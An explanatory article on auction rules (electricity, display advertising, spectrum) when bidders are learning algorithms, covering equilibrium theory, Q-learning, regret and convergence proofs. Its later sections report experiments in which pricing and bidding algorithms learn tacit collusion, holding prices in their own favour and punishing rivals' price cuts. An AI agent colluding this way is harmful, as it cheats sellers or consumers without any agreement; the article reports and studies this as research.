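# Auction rules when every bidder is a learning agent

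## Auction rules, learning bidders and four meanings of stability

An auction is a way of buying or selling in which the participants' bids determine who trades and at what price. Governments use auctions to assign radio spectrum, grid operators use them to buy electricity, and websites use them to fill advertising space while a page loads. Written rules determine which bid wins, what the winner pays and what the losers find out afterwards. Auction theory, the branch of economics that studies these rules, predicts how bidders will behave under each of them, and auction designers have relied on its predictions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (2020) gives the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, awarded to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson.

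The predictions concern bidders who know what an item is worth to them and reason about what others will do. Many bidders are now programs, and some of these are learning agents, which adjust how they bid based on their own past results. Researchers who have studied markets full of learning agents disagree about whether bidding settles at the competitive outcome, settles at prices that favour the bidders, or need not settle at all. They disagree partly because the word "stable" can refer to at least four separate properties of a market.

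### How the three markets sell

A wholesale power market buys electricity from many plants at once. New England's grid operator does this every five minutes, according to ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set in the Wholesale Energy Markets*. Each plant's owner offers a quantity at a price, and software accepts the offers from lowest price to highest until supply meets demand. In this format, called a uniform-price auction, every accepted seller receives the same price. The marginal plant, which would supply the next unit if demand rose, sets that price. It is the last accepted plant as long as that plant has output to spare. If the marginal plant's offer is $50, a seller who offered $20 also gets $50.

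The operator holds two sales, one a day ahead for each hour and one in real time to cover the difference between what was planned and what is needed. In an example from ISO New England, a plant that sells 100 megawatts a day ahead at $52 and another 50 in real time at $55 collects $5,200 for the first sale and $2,750 for the second.

A single price works only while the power lines can carry electricity to wherever buyers want it. When a line fills up, the next unit for buyers beyond it has to come from a more expensive plant on their side, and the price there rises. American markets therefore compute a price for each location. FERC, the federal energy regulator, divides this price into the cost of producing the next unit of energy, the energy lost along the lines, and congestion. Some regions set prices at many individual points on the grid (New England has 900), while others set one price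 for a larger zone.

Display advertising, which fills space on web pages and in apps, is sold one impression (one showing of one ad to one person) at a time. When someone opens a page, an exchange sends a description of the impression to the buyers' bidding software, which picks an advertiser from its list of clients and returns a bid. The whole process takes around 100 milliseconds, according to Google. Google's developer documentation sets the bid deadline at between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, and late bids do not count. Each bid request also states the pricing rule, according to the trade site PPC Land. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, paying its own bid in the first and the second-highest bid in the second.

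Google moved its display exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in September 2019. Bigler (2019), in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, added that Google would start telling buyers, after each auction, the minimum bid that would have won it. In September 2026 a federal court ordered Google's exchange to send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

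Spectrum licences, which give the right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area, sell far more slowly. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a clock auction, in which prices rise round by round. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) describes the procedures the commission proposed for its latest sale. In each round, every licence has a price range that runs from the previous round's final price to a higher "clock" price. A bidder either stays in at the clock price or names the price in the range at which it would drop out. It may also leave a proxy instruction, which keeps it in automatically up to a price it chooses. The sale ends when no licence has more than one remaining bidder.

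In one of the guide's examples, the price range is $200,000 to $220,000. One bidder would drop out at $202,000 and its rival at $218,000. The price stops at $202,000, and the rival gets the licence for that amount unless another bidder comes in. The actual auction ran from 2 June to 23 June 2026. FCC (2026) reports 17 qualified bidders, 72 rounds and 200 licences. The results page, FCC's *Auction 113*, lists seven winners and gross proceeds of $3.57 billion.

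### What designers relied on

The second-price auction is best known for being truthful, which means that a bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Suppose Ada values an item at $10 and Ben values it at $6. If both bid their values, Ada wins, pays Ben's bid of $6 and comes out $4 ahead. Bidding $8 would gain her nothing, because she would still win and pay $6. Bidding $5 would lose her the item and the $4. Ben gets nothing by bidding his value, but to win he would have to bid more than $10 and then pay $10 for something he values at $6. A bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, and the rival's bid determines what it pays, so no bidder needs to guess what the others will do.

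The clock auction for a single licence follows the same logic. The price rises until only one bidder is left, so the winner pays roughly what the runner-up was willing to pay, as in the FCC's example. Governments had a practical reason to prefer this to sealed second-price bids. *Spectrum Auction Design* (Brero, 2025) reports that when New Zealand tried sealed second-price sales in 1990, one company bid NZ$7 million for a licence and paid NZ$5,000.

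In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders shade their bids, meaning they bid less than their value. How much to shade depends on what the others do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by changing its own alone. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses the textbook case as its benchmark. Two bidders draw their values uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bids half its value. Against a rival who does this, a bid of *b* wins with probability 2*b* and earns *v* − *b* when it wins, so the expected profit is 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is highest at *b* = *v*/2.

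Under standard assumptions, the revenue equivalence theorem shows that the seller earns the same on average whether winners pay their own bids or the second-highest bid. The assumptions are that there is a single item, that bidders care only about expected profit, that each knows its own value, that the values are independent draws from the same distribution, that the item goes to whoever values it most, and that a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to earn nothing. In the textbook case of two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. A second-price auction brings in the lower value and a first-price auction brings in half the higher value, so both average 1/3. Revenue from individual sales still differs. With values of 0.9 and 0.6, the second-price auction collects 0.60 and the first-price auction 0.45. With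 values of 0.9 and 0.2, the first-price auction still collects 0.45, but the second-price auction collects only 0.20.

The uniform-price auction for electricity rests on a looser argument. ISO New England reasons that sellers have an incentive to offer at true cost, since a seller who asks for too much may not run and would then earn nothing. This argument works well for a plant that is sure another plant will set the price. It is weaker for the marginal plant, which sets the price and can raise its own payment, and everyone else's, by asking for slightly more, as long as it stays below the next offer. Simulations of electricity markets focus largely on this incentive and on withholding, the practice of offering less capacity, or offering it at a higher price, to push up the market price.

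Equilibrium reasoning alone cannot predict the outcome of even a second-price auction, because truthful bidding is only one of the equilibria. Feng and colleagues give the case of one bidder with value 1 and another with value 0.5. Any two bids between 0.5 and 1 form an equilibrium if the high-value bidder bids more, so the price could be anything in that range. When both values vary at random, it is also an equilibrium for one bidder always to bid 1 and the other always to bid 0, which gives the seller nothing and often gives the item to the bidder who values it less. Economists set such cases aside because they expect sensible people to bid truthfully. For programs that learn from results, researchers have to show that the bids converge to truthful ones.

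### How a learning bidder differs

Ada did not need to know anything about Ben, but the first-price bidder in the textbook case needed to know that the auction was first-price, how many rivals there were, how their values were distributed, and that they were reasoning in the same way. A learning agent may know none of this. Feng and colleagues allow their learners to be ignorant of both the distribution of values and the auction format. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tell theirs only whether they won. Such an agent relies instead on repeated auctions, which are plentiful in advertising. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone sells over 25 million impressions a day, at one ad per page.

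The agent's rivals are learning too, so each bidder's own behaviour helps change the payoffs it is trying to estimate. A bid that paid well last week may pay badly this week because a rival has responded to it, and the rival's response will change again when the agent changes its bid.

Q-learning is a simple method that many of the experiments use. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a reward, here the bidder's profit. The agent keeps a number Q(*b*) for every bid *b* it might make, an estimate of what that bid is worth once later profits count as well. After bidding *b* and earning the profit *r*, it revises that number:

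new Q(*b*) = (1 − α) · Q(*b*) + α · [ *r* + γ · max Q ]

The update keeps most of the old estimate and mixes in a small part of a new one, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best bid currently known. The learning rate α sets the size of that part, and so how fast old experience fades. The discount factor γ sets how much future profit counts. Banchio and Skrzypacz set α to 0.05 and γ to 0.99. Suppose an agent values the item at 1, its best bid is 0.30, and its estimate for that bid is 35. A win earns 0.70 and raises the estimate to 35.0175. A loss earns nothing and lowers it to 34.9825. The estimate therefore holds steady on average if the agent wins half the time, as it does when a rival also bids 0.30.

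The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. In the main version of the experiment, these random bids become rarer over time. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best strategy for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that no such guarantee exists in general when several Q-learners face each other, because the environment is no longer fixed.

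Other research starts from a yardstick of performance, which any number of algorithms might meet. Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned with the best single fixed bid in hindsight:

regret = max over *b* of ∑ *u*ₜ(*b*) − ∑ *u*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

Here *u*ₜ(*b*) is the profit that a bid of *b* would have earned in auction *t*, given what the rivals bid, and *b*ₜ is the agent's actual bid. Regret is the largest total profit that any single bid, repeated in every auction, would have earned, minus what the agent earned. Suppose an agent values each item at 1 and bids 0.50 in each of three first-price auctions, where bids are in steps of 0.05. If the rival bids 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30, the agent wins twice and earns 1.00. Bidding 0.35 every time would also have won twice but earned 1.30, the most any constant bid could have earned. The agent's regret is 0.30, or 0.10 per auction.

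A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero as the auctions go on. Mean-based learners, which include many standard no-regret methods, rarely play an action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. Both definitions take the rivals' bids as given and ignore how the rivals would have reacted to a different bid. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example of a first-price auction with two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency. Splitting the wins, each earns about 0.271 per auction. A constant bid just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 would earn at most 0.27, and one just above 0 would earn 0.25. Neither bidder has any regret, yet the seller collects only about 0.46 on average. Economists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. The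 long-run pattern of bids among no-regret learners always approaches the set of these equilibria, which is wide.

Commercial bidding programs often have a goal other than profit. An autobidder bids for an advertiser to meet a target, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) surveys these systems, which turn the advertiser's goal and limits into a bid for each auction. Because an autobidder maximizes volume and treats cost only as a limit, Ada's reason for bidding $10 does not apply to it.

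### Four meanings of "stable"

"Stable" can mean four things in a market of learning agents. The first is that the bids have stopped moving. The second is that no bidder could gain by deviating (switching strategy while the others keep theirs). Exploitability, the most that any one bidder could gain this way, measures how far a market is from that condition. The third is that prices stay at the competitive outcome, which is the equilibrium of a single auction or, in power markets, the result of offers at true cost. The fourth is that the goods keep going to those who value them most, which economists call efficiency. All four hold in the textbook equilibrium of a second-price auction with fixed values, but among learning agents some can hold while others fail.

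Bids can stop changing even when a bidder would earn more by changing its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with two Q-learners that valued the item at 1 and chose bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The equilibrium bid in a single auction is 0.95 in both first-price and second-price auctions, so theory predicts the same revenue from each. The learners did end at 0.95 in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they ended at an average of 0.24. At a shared bid of 0.25, each learner earns 0.375 per auction. A bid of 0.30 would win every time and earn 0.70, at least until the rival reacted, so the exploitability is large, at 0.325 per auction. The bids stop changing partly because the learners are set up to experiment less over time. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let them keep experimenting at a low rate for 100 million auctions, the bids kept moving among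 several low levels, all far below 0.95.

Conversely, prices can stay close to the competitive level while the bids never settle. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, the lower of which draws half as many clicks as the upper, between two no-regret learners with equal values. The two bids rise and fall almost in step, without end. The single-auction equilibrium would give the seller 33% of the total value, and the learners gave it 31%. It therefore matters whether a claim of convergence is about the bids themselves or their long-run average. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two because a bidder whose strategy is right only on average may have to keep changing it and may earn very different amounts from one period to the next.

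A second-price auction between learning bidders can be efficient and still raise much less revenue than truthful bidding would. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, two learners with values of 1 and 0.5 meet in repeated second-price auctions. Both use multiplicative weights, a no-regret method that shifts probability towards bids that have done well. After a short opening phase the high-value learner always wins, so the allocation is efficient. But the high-value learner pays about 0.27 on average, where truthful bidding would have it pay 0.50, so the seller loses almost half its revenue. Once the high-value learner always bids above 0.5, every bid the low-value learner can make earns zero. The low-value learner therefore gets no feedback that favours bidding its full value, and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. The high-value learner can't gain by deviating either, because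 any bid above 0.5 does equally well.

Finally, a market where no bidder can do better by changing its bid can still send goods to buyers who value them less. Aggarwal and colleagues report that when autobidders meet in second-price auctions, an equilibrium can lose up to half of the achievable value. An example with two auctions shows how value is lost. Autobidder A values the first impression at 1 and the second at 0.1, while autobidder B values them at 0 and 1. Each maximizes the value it receives, subject to spending no more than that value. A wins the first impression for nothing, which leaves it room to overpay for the second, so it bids 1.1. B bids its value of 1 and loses. A pays 1 in total for impressions worth 1.1 to it, which is within its limit. B could win the second impression only by paying 1.1 for something worth 1, exceeding its limit. Neither can improve, and together they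 get a value of 1.1 out of a possible 2.

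## The case that learning bidders settle at the competitive outcome

Autobidders can lose value in second-price auctions because they maximize volume, but learners that maximize profit have a better record. Several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, such learners end up at the equilibrium of a single auction or within a step or two of it. On this view, a program can bid well without understanding the auction, as long as it stops making bids that keep earning less than other bids. When every bidder does this, poor bids disappear one after another until only equilibrium bids remain.

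### How bids climb

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If one of them picks among these 19 bids at random, the other's best bid is 0.50. It beats nine of the bids and ties with one, so it wins half the time and earns 0.25 on average. A bid of 0.45 earns 0.246, and a bid of 0.55 earns 0.249.

If both bidders move to 0.50, the best reply changes to 0.55, which wins every auction and earns 0.45, while matching the rival still earns 0.25. Against a rival at 0.55, a bid of 0.60 earns 0.40 and a matching bid only 0.225. Bidding 0.05 more than the rival doubles the number of wins and lowers the profit on each by only 0.05, so outbidding is more profitable than matching until the rival reaches 0.90. There a matching bid wins half the auctions at a profit of 0.10, while 0.95 wins all of them at a profit of 0.05, so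 the two earn the same. The bids can stop rising at either of two equilibria, with both bidders at 0.90 or both at 0.95. With finer steps, both equilibria move closer to 1.

In this story each bidder reacts to its rival's latest bid, whereas most learning programs react to a long history of bids. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, give an argument that works for the whole history. The two lowest bids are 0.05 and 0.10. Against a rival at 0.05, they earn 0.475 and 0.90 respectively. Against a rival at 0.10, they earn nothing and 0.45. Against anything higher, both lose. Whatever mix of bids the rival has made, 0.10 would have earned at least as much on average, so the learner drops 0.05. Once both bidders have dropped it, 0.10 is the lowest bid left, and they drop it in favor of 0.15 for the same reason. The process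 removes every bid up to 0.85 and then stops. Game theorists call this the iterated elimination of dominated strategies, where a dominated strategy is one that some other strategy always matches or beats.

The argument assumes that bidders are mean-based learners, which nearly stop making bids whose average profit is poor. For each bid *b*, let α(*b*) be the average profit, between 0 and 1, that *b* would have earned in all auctions so far, given what the rivals bid. A learner is mean-based if there is a threshold γₜ, shrinking to zero over time, such that the learner bids *b* in auction *t* with a probability of at most γₜ whenever another bid's average beats α(*b*) by more than γₜ. The simplest example is "follow the leader", which always makes the bid with the best average so far. Another is ε-greedy, which does the same except for a small and shrinking share of random bids.

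Multiplicative weights also qualifies when it gives each bid a weight of *e* raised to the power of εₜ times that bid's total past profit, with εₜ shrinking over time. If εₜ is 1/√*t* and one bid has averaged 0.2 more profit per auction than another, the learner is about seven times as likely to make the better bid after 100 auctions and about 485 million times as likely after 10,000.

### Proofs for first-price auctions

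Deng and colleagues assume that each bidder's value stays fixed and that every bidder uses a mean-based algorithm. Their result depends on how many bidders have the highest value. With three or more, the fraction of auctions in which they all bid one step below their value tends to 1, and so does each one's probability of making that bid. A third bidder makes the tie at 0.90 unstable, because three bidders at 0.90 earn 0.033 each and any of them would earn 0.05 by bidding 0.95.

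With two top-value bidders, the share of auctions in equilibrium still tends to 1, but the bidders can settle at either of two equilibrium bids. Deng and colleagues simulated two bidders with a value of 4 and whole-number bids from 0 to 3, in 1,000 runs of 2,000 auctions. The ε-greedy learners settled at 2 in 868 runs and at 3 in the other 132, while multiplicative weights settled at 3 every time. Convergence is also weaker than with three bidders, because a mean-based learner can make the lower equilibrium bid in nearly all auctions and still, with certainty, return to the higher one infinitely often.

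When only one bidder has the highest value, mean-based learners may never reach an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues give an example with values of 10, 7 and 7, in which all three bidders follow the leader. The first always bids 7. In every three auctions, the second and third bidders each bid 6 once while the other bids 1, and both bid 1 in the remaining auction. The first bidder could have won that auction with a bid of 2. It does not switch because 2 would have won only a third of the time, for an average of 2.67, while 7 always wins and earns 3. The bids never settle, but the price is still competitive, because the bidder with the highest value always wins and pays the second-highest value.

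Kolumbus and Nisan studied two mean-based, no-regret learners with unequal values in repeated first-price auctions. They proved that if the long-run distribution of bids settles, the higher-value bidder almost always wins and pays close to the lower value. Their theorem assumes that the distribution settles, though they conjecture that it does for multiplicative weights. Deng and colleagues drop this assumption for the case where the two values are equal.

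The theorem rules out the no-regret pattern in which two bidders always match each other at 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, because a mean-based learner would not follow it. Against a rival who does, a constant bid of 0 would average 0.125 and a constant bid of 0.47 would average 0.265, so the learner would soon rarely bid 0. The rest of the pattern would then break down from the lowest bid up, as the low bids do on the grid.

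Deng et al. and Kolumbus and Nisan both cite search advertising data in which bids are consistent with no-regret learning. But bidders can have low regret even when prices are far below the competitive level, so these data support the case for competition only if the bidding programs are also mean-based.

A further weakness is that convergence may be slow. Deng and colleagues prove convergence by dividing time into periods, each long enough that earlier low bids carry little weight in the learners' averages before the learners eliminate the next low bid. For three bidders with the highest value, this gives an upper limit on convergence time that grows exponentially with the number of bid steps. Their simulated bidders converged much sooner, but Kolumbus and Nisan report that two multiplicative-weights learners with equal values converged very slowly, perhaps more slowly than in any of their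 other simulations.

### Proofs with changing values

Feng and colleagues studied bidders who draw a new value for every auction and keep a separate record of past profits for each possible value. All of them begin with a phase of random bidding and then follow a mean-based algorithm.

In second-price auctions with any number of bidders, each bidder bids exactly its value with high probability at every time after the random phase. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as that phase gets longer. The theorem assumes that every possible value has some chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals.

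For the reasons in Ada's example, no bid ever does better than a truthful one, and any other bid sometimes does worse while rivals are bidding at random. Truthful bidding therefore builds up the best record. If the rivals later become truthful too, truthful bidding keeps its advantage, because their bids still vary at random with their values. Most of the proof shows that the advantage lasts through the period in between, when everyone is learning.

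Feng and colleagues extend the result to the sale of several advertising slots at once under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which generalizes the second-price auction by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. They also prove convergence in first-price auctions, but only for two bidders with uniformly distributed values. Each bidder learns to bid half its value, rounded up to the grid of allowed bids.

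The restriction reflects a real difficulty. Bidding half one's value is a best reply to a rival who does the same, but not to every rival, so it may not be the best bid while the rival is still learning. Economists have no general formula for the equilibrium when bidders have different value distributions. Deng and colleagues add that no known algorithm computes it efficiently in all cases, which makes it unlikely that a simple learning rule always finds it.

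Feng and colleagues' experiments cover more cases than their proofs. Simulated ε-greedy bidders converged to the equilibrium in first-price and second-price auctions, including with more than two bidders. Pairs of deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate what each bid is worth, also converged in both formats. By contrast, Banchio and Skrzypacz found low first-price bids among simpler Q-learners with fixed values.

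According to Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Ahunbay and Bichler proved similar results in 2025 for bidders that use gradient ascent, adjusting their strategies by small steps in whatever direction raises profit. Hartline and colleagues also prove that in some games a broad class of learning algorithms cannot reach a Nash equilibrium, even on average over time. The case for convergence therefore depends on the structure of auctions and similar markets rather than on a general law of learning.

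### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Small changes to an algorithm can stop it from being mean-based. One common version of multiplicative weights loses the property because it lowers its learning rate over time, which makes early results count for more than late ones. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, use a weaker property instead. They call an action δ-dominated if some other action has beaten it in all but a fraction δ of past rounds. A domination-avoiding learner learns to almost never play such actions. Formally, for every ε there is a δ such that, in a long enough run, the learner plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its opponents do.

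This requirement depends only on how often one action has done worse than another, while the mean-based definition also depends on by how much. All mean-based learners meet it, as do the version of multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate and algorithms that minimize internal regret. Internal regret is what a learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used the first. A learner that keeps separate records for different situations, such as the rival's last price, can still be domination-avoiding.

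Nisan and Zerah prove that when such learners play any finite game together, they eventually almost never play an action that iterated elimination removes. They first drop actions that do worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Some of the remaining actions made sense only against the dropped ones. Those remaining actions now do worse in nearly every round, so the learners drop them too.

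They apply this to a market where two sellers set prices and the cheaper seller wins more of the buyers, but not all of them. In the simplest version, the sellers have no costs and every buyer buys from one of them. A seller that charges *p* against a rival's *q* gets a share 1/(1 + *e*^(*p* − *q*)) of the buyers, and in equilibrium both charge 2.

Suppose prices can go up to 10. If the rival charges 10, matching that price earns 5, but charging about 8.05 earns about 7.05. Any price above 8.05 earns less than 8.05 does, whatever the rival charges, so both sellers stop charging more than 8.05. Once 8.05 is the highest price in use, the best reply to it is about 6.37, and the highest price then falls to about 4.99 and 3.92. Prices below about 1.28 disappear too, because 1.28 is the best price even against a rival that charges nothing. In general, Nisan and Zerah prove that the share of rounds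 with prices within two grid steps of the equilibrium tends to 1.

In Nisan and Zerah's simulations, which ran for a million rounds with 15 possible prices, two standard no-regret algorithms reached the equilibrium price. But Nisan and Zerah also prove that low regret doesn't guarantee this, because some no-regret learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices. The theorem doesn't cover Q-learners, because they also count later profits.

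The theorem is less useful for auctions than its generality suggests. It rules out an action only if another one does strictly better against everything the rivals still play. In a first-price auction, bids of 0.05 and 0.10 both earn nothing when the rival bids 0.95, so 0.05 does not count as dominated if a rival regularly bids that high. Proofs for auctions still assume mean-based learners, for which a lower average payoff is enough to rule out an action.

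### Neural networks that learn by self-play

The proofs cover simple auctions, while real ones may sell many items to bidders with different information. For these more complex auctions, the evidence comes from experiments with neural networks. *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* (Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called neural pseudogradient ascent. A network takes a bidder's value and returns a bid. Copies of the network play large batches of simulated auctions against one another, and each round of training adjusts the network towards whatever earned more.

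The usual way of training a network fails here because it follows the measured slope of profit, which always points towards lower bids. Raising a winning bid slightly only raises the price, and raising a losing bid slightly usually changes nothing, so the networks learn to bid zero. Bichler and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the network, see how much each version earns, and move towards the better ones. This method accounts for the jump in profit when a losing bid becomes a winning one.

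Bichler and colleagues tested the networks in a model that economists use to discuss spectrum sales. Two local bidders each want one of two licences, and a global bidder wants both. Economists had already worked out the equilibrium by hand for several pricing rules, and the networks reproduced it almost perfectly. The researchers measured closeness by the share of profit a bidder loses by playing the learned strategy instead of the equilibrium strategy against rivals in equilibrium. They also reported the distance between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids, because a strategy can lose almost no profit and still be far from the equilibrium.

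For auctions with no known equilibrium, the researchers estimated exploitability, the loss from not switching to a better bid, by trying 1,024 alternative bids at each sampled value. After 15 minutes of training, the estimated loss was under 1% both in first-price sales of four identical items to four bidders and in sales where six bidders bid on packages drawn from five items.

Other papers apply the method to more kinds of sale. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, applied it to sales where bidders can bid on packages of items. *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* covers bidders with different value distributions. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) extends these successes to markets where sellers bid as well as buyers.

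*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes simpler learning algorithms that run on a grid of values and bids, without neural networks. The algorithms solve symmetric auctions in seconds, and the researchers can bound the error that the grid introduces.

Some theory supports these results. If all bidders are alike and share one network, the training provably reaches a local equilibrium, where no bidder gains by a small change of strategy. Researchers have to check by simulation whether a larger change would help. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025), in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, still describe the reasons for convergence as elusive.

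The experiments are strong evidence that learning can find the equilibrium of a complicated auction, but weaker evidence that rival companies' programs, each learning from its own live results, would reach it. The networks train on simulated auctions with the correct distribution of values. Each update follows the average profit over a large batch of separate auctions and ignores how rivals might respond later. Bidders that share one network also cannot take advantage of one another.

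### The trouble with second-price auctions

The main objection comes from the second-price auction, which theory recommends for its truthfulness. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation of this auction between learners with fixed values of 1 and 0.5, the price averages 0.27 instead of the competitive price of 0.50. They also prove that with two multiplicative-weights learners and unequal values, the higher-value bidder always wins in the long run, and the average price stays strictly below the lower value.

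The proof relies on the losing bidder rarely getting useful feedback. Its weights change only when the winner bids below the loser's value, which happens a limited number of times, so the loser's bids stay scattered. An even spread between 0 and 0.5 would give a price of 0.25. The price is slightly higher because the loser won a few early auctions, mostly with its higher bids.

The low price gives advertisers a reason to misreport their values to their own bidding agents. Suppose one advertiser values each item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If both enter their true values, the first advertiser always loses and earns nothing. If it enters 1 instead, its agent behaves like the high-value bidder in the simulation and wins almost every auction at about 0.27. The advertiser then gains about 0.13 each time it wins, even though its rival values the item more.

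A higher false value works even better, because the agent then bids below 0.5 less often in the early auctions and the rival learns less. The price falls towards half the rival's declared value. Exaggerating can therefore be profitable even against a rival who values the item nearly twice as much.

Kolumbus and Nisan find that advertisers can also gain by misreporting their values to their own agents in the generalized second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell several advertising slots at once. In the single-item first-price auction, they find that the learners' outcome matches that of a truthful second-price auction, so an advertiser does best by giving its agent its true value.

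One reply is that bidders can explore first. If the rival bids at random between 0 and 1, a bidder with a value of 0.5 earns 0.125 per auction by bidding 0.50 and about 0.094 by bidding 0.25. After a thousand such auctions, the truthful bid leads by about 31 in total profit. Later rounds cannot reduce that lead, because in a truthful auction no other bid ever earns more than the truthful one. Kolumbus and Nisan accept that a long enough random phase leads to truthful bidding, but standard algorithms do not include one. It is also unclear why an advertiser would pay for one, since with fixed values the lower-value bidder still loses every auction and the seller gets the benefit.

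Changing values are a more natural remedy. If the rival's value varies, some of its bids fall below 0.5, and a bidder with a value of 0.5 keeps getting evidence that truthful bids win profitable auctions that lower bids lose. Values probably vary in much of display advertising, since each impression shows an ad to a different person. But Feng and colleagues' theorem assumes the random opening phase as well as changing values, so it does not establish that changing values are enough. Values are also fairly stable in some markets. Deng and colleagues give the example of a few large travel agencies that compete repeatedly for the same hotel-booking slot.

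More bidders should also narrow the gap, because the winner pays the highest losing bid. If the losers all have a value of 0.5 and their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the highest losing bid averages 0.25 with one loser, 0.40 with four and 0.45 with nine. Kolumbus and Nisan agree that sellers should lose less when there are many advertisers with varying values, but think it far from clear that the loss would be small.

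## The case that learning bidders hold prices in their own favour

The bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price simulations compete for every item, and the seller loses money only because the losing bidder learns too little. A seller could lose much more if the bidders stopped competing. Economists call it tacit collusion when bidders hold prices in their own favour without any agreement, each giving up an immediate gain from bidding differently. Colluding buyers in an auction keep bids low, just as colluding sellers in a shop market keep prices high.

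Scholars and policymakers had already warned that pricing programs might learn to collude, and the best-known evidence comes from an experiment with simulated sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners repeatedly set prices for competing products until their strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Each learner chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price (which gives the two sellers the highest joint profit). Each learner could base its choice on both prices from the previous round. The sellers could not communicate, and their programs contained no instruction to cooperate.

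In this market each seller earns about 0.223 per round at competitive prices and 0.337 at monopoly prices. In the main version of the experiment, the learners captured 85% of the difference, which gave them about 0.32 each per round. This share ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs whose prices had settled and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut, and the seller that cut first lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. Across all pairs, the cut was unprofitable more than 95%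 of the time. The researchers concluded that the learners had learned to punish price cuts. Learners with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a cut, stayed close to the competitive price.

### The auction experiment

In first-price auctions, however, learners can keep bids low without any memory of past bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to both. The bids ended at 0.95 in second-price auctions but at an average of only 0.24 in first-price auctions. Each learner stored only 19 estimates, one for each possible bid, so it couldn't base its next bid on its rival's last one.

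Each learner starts with estimates higher than any bid could justify, so it tries every bid until the estimates have come down. It also bids at random 2.5% of the time at the start, but this share falls so quickly that it makes only about 125 random bids in a run of a million auctions. In each first-price run, the learners ended at the same bid, but that bid varied widely from run to run. The final second-price bids did not vary. Runs of 10 million and 100 million auctions gave nearly identical results.

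Repeated-game theory does not predict this gap. Suppose both bidders bid 0.05, and if either ever bids more, both switch to 0.95 for good. This arrangement holds if the bidders care enough about future profit, which in this auction means a discount factor of at least 0.49 under first-price rules and 0.51 under second-price rules. The two formats should therefore be about equally prone to collusion. Bidders could also take turns winning. Under second-price rules, a discount factor of 0.03 is enough for this, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 to keep the other out and still pay only 0.05. If anything, the theory suggests that the second-price auction is riskier for the seller.

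### Why first-price bids come back down

Suppose both bidders have settled on 0.20. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.40 on average. The table shows what one bidder would earn per auction by bidding more while its rival stays at 0.20.

| New bid | First-price profit | Second-price profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
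| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Under first-price rules, a higher bid is profitable only if it is below 0.60, and the best choice is the lowest bid that wins. Under second-price rules, all higher bids are equally profitable.

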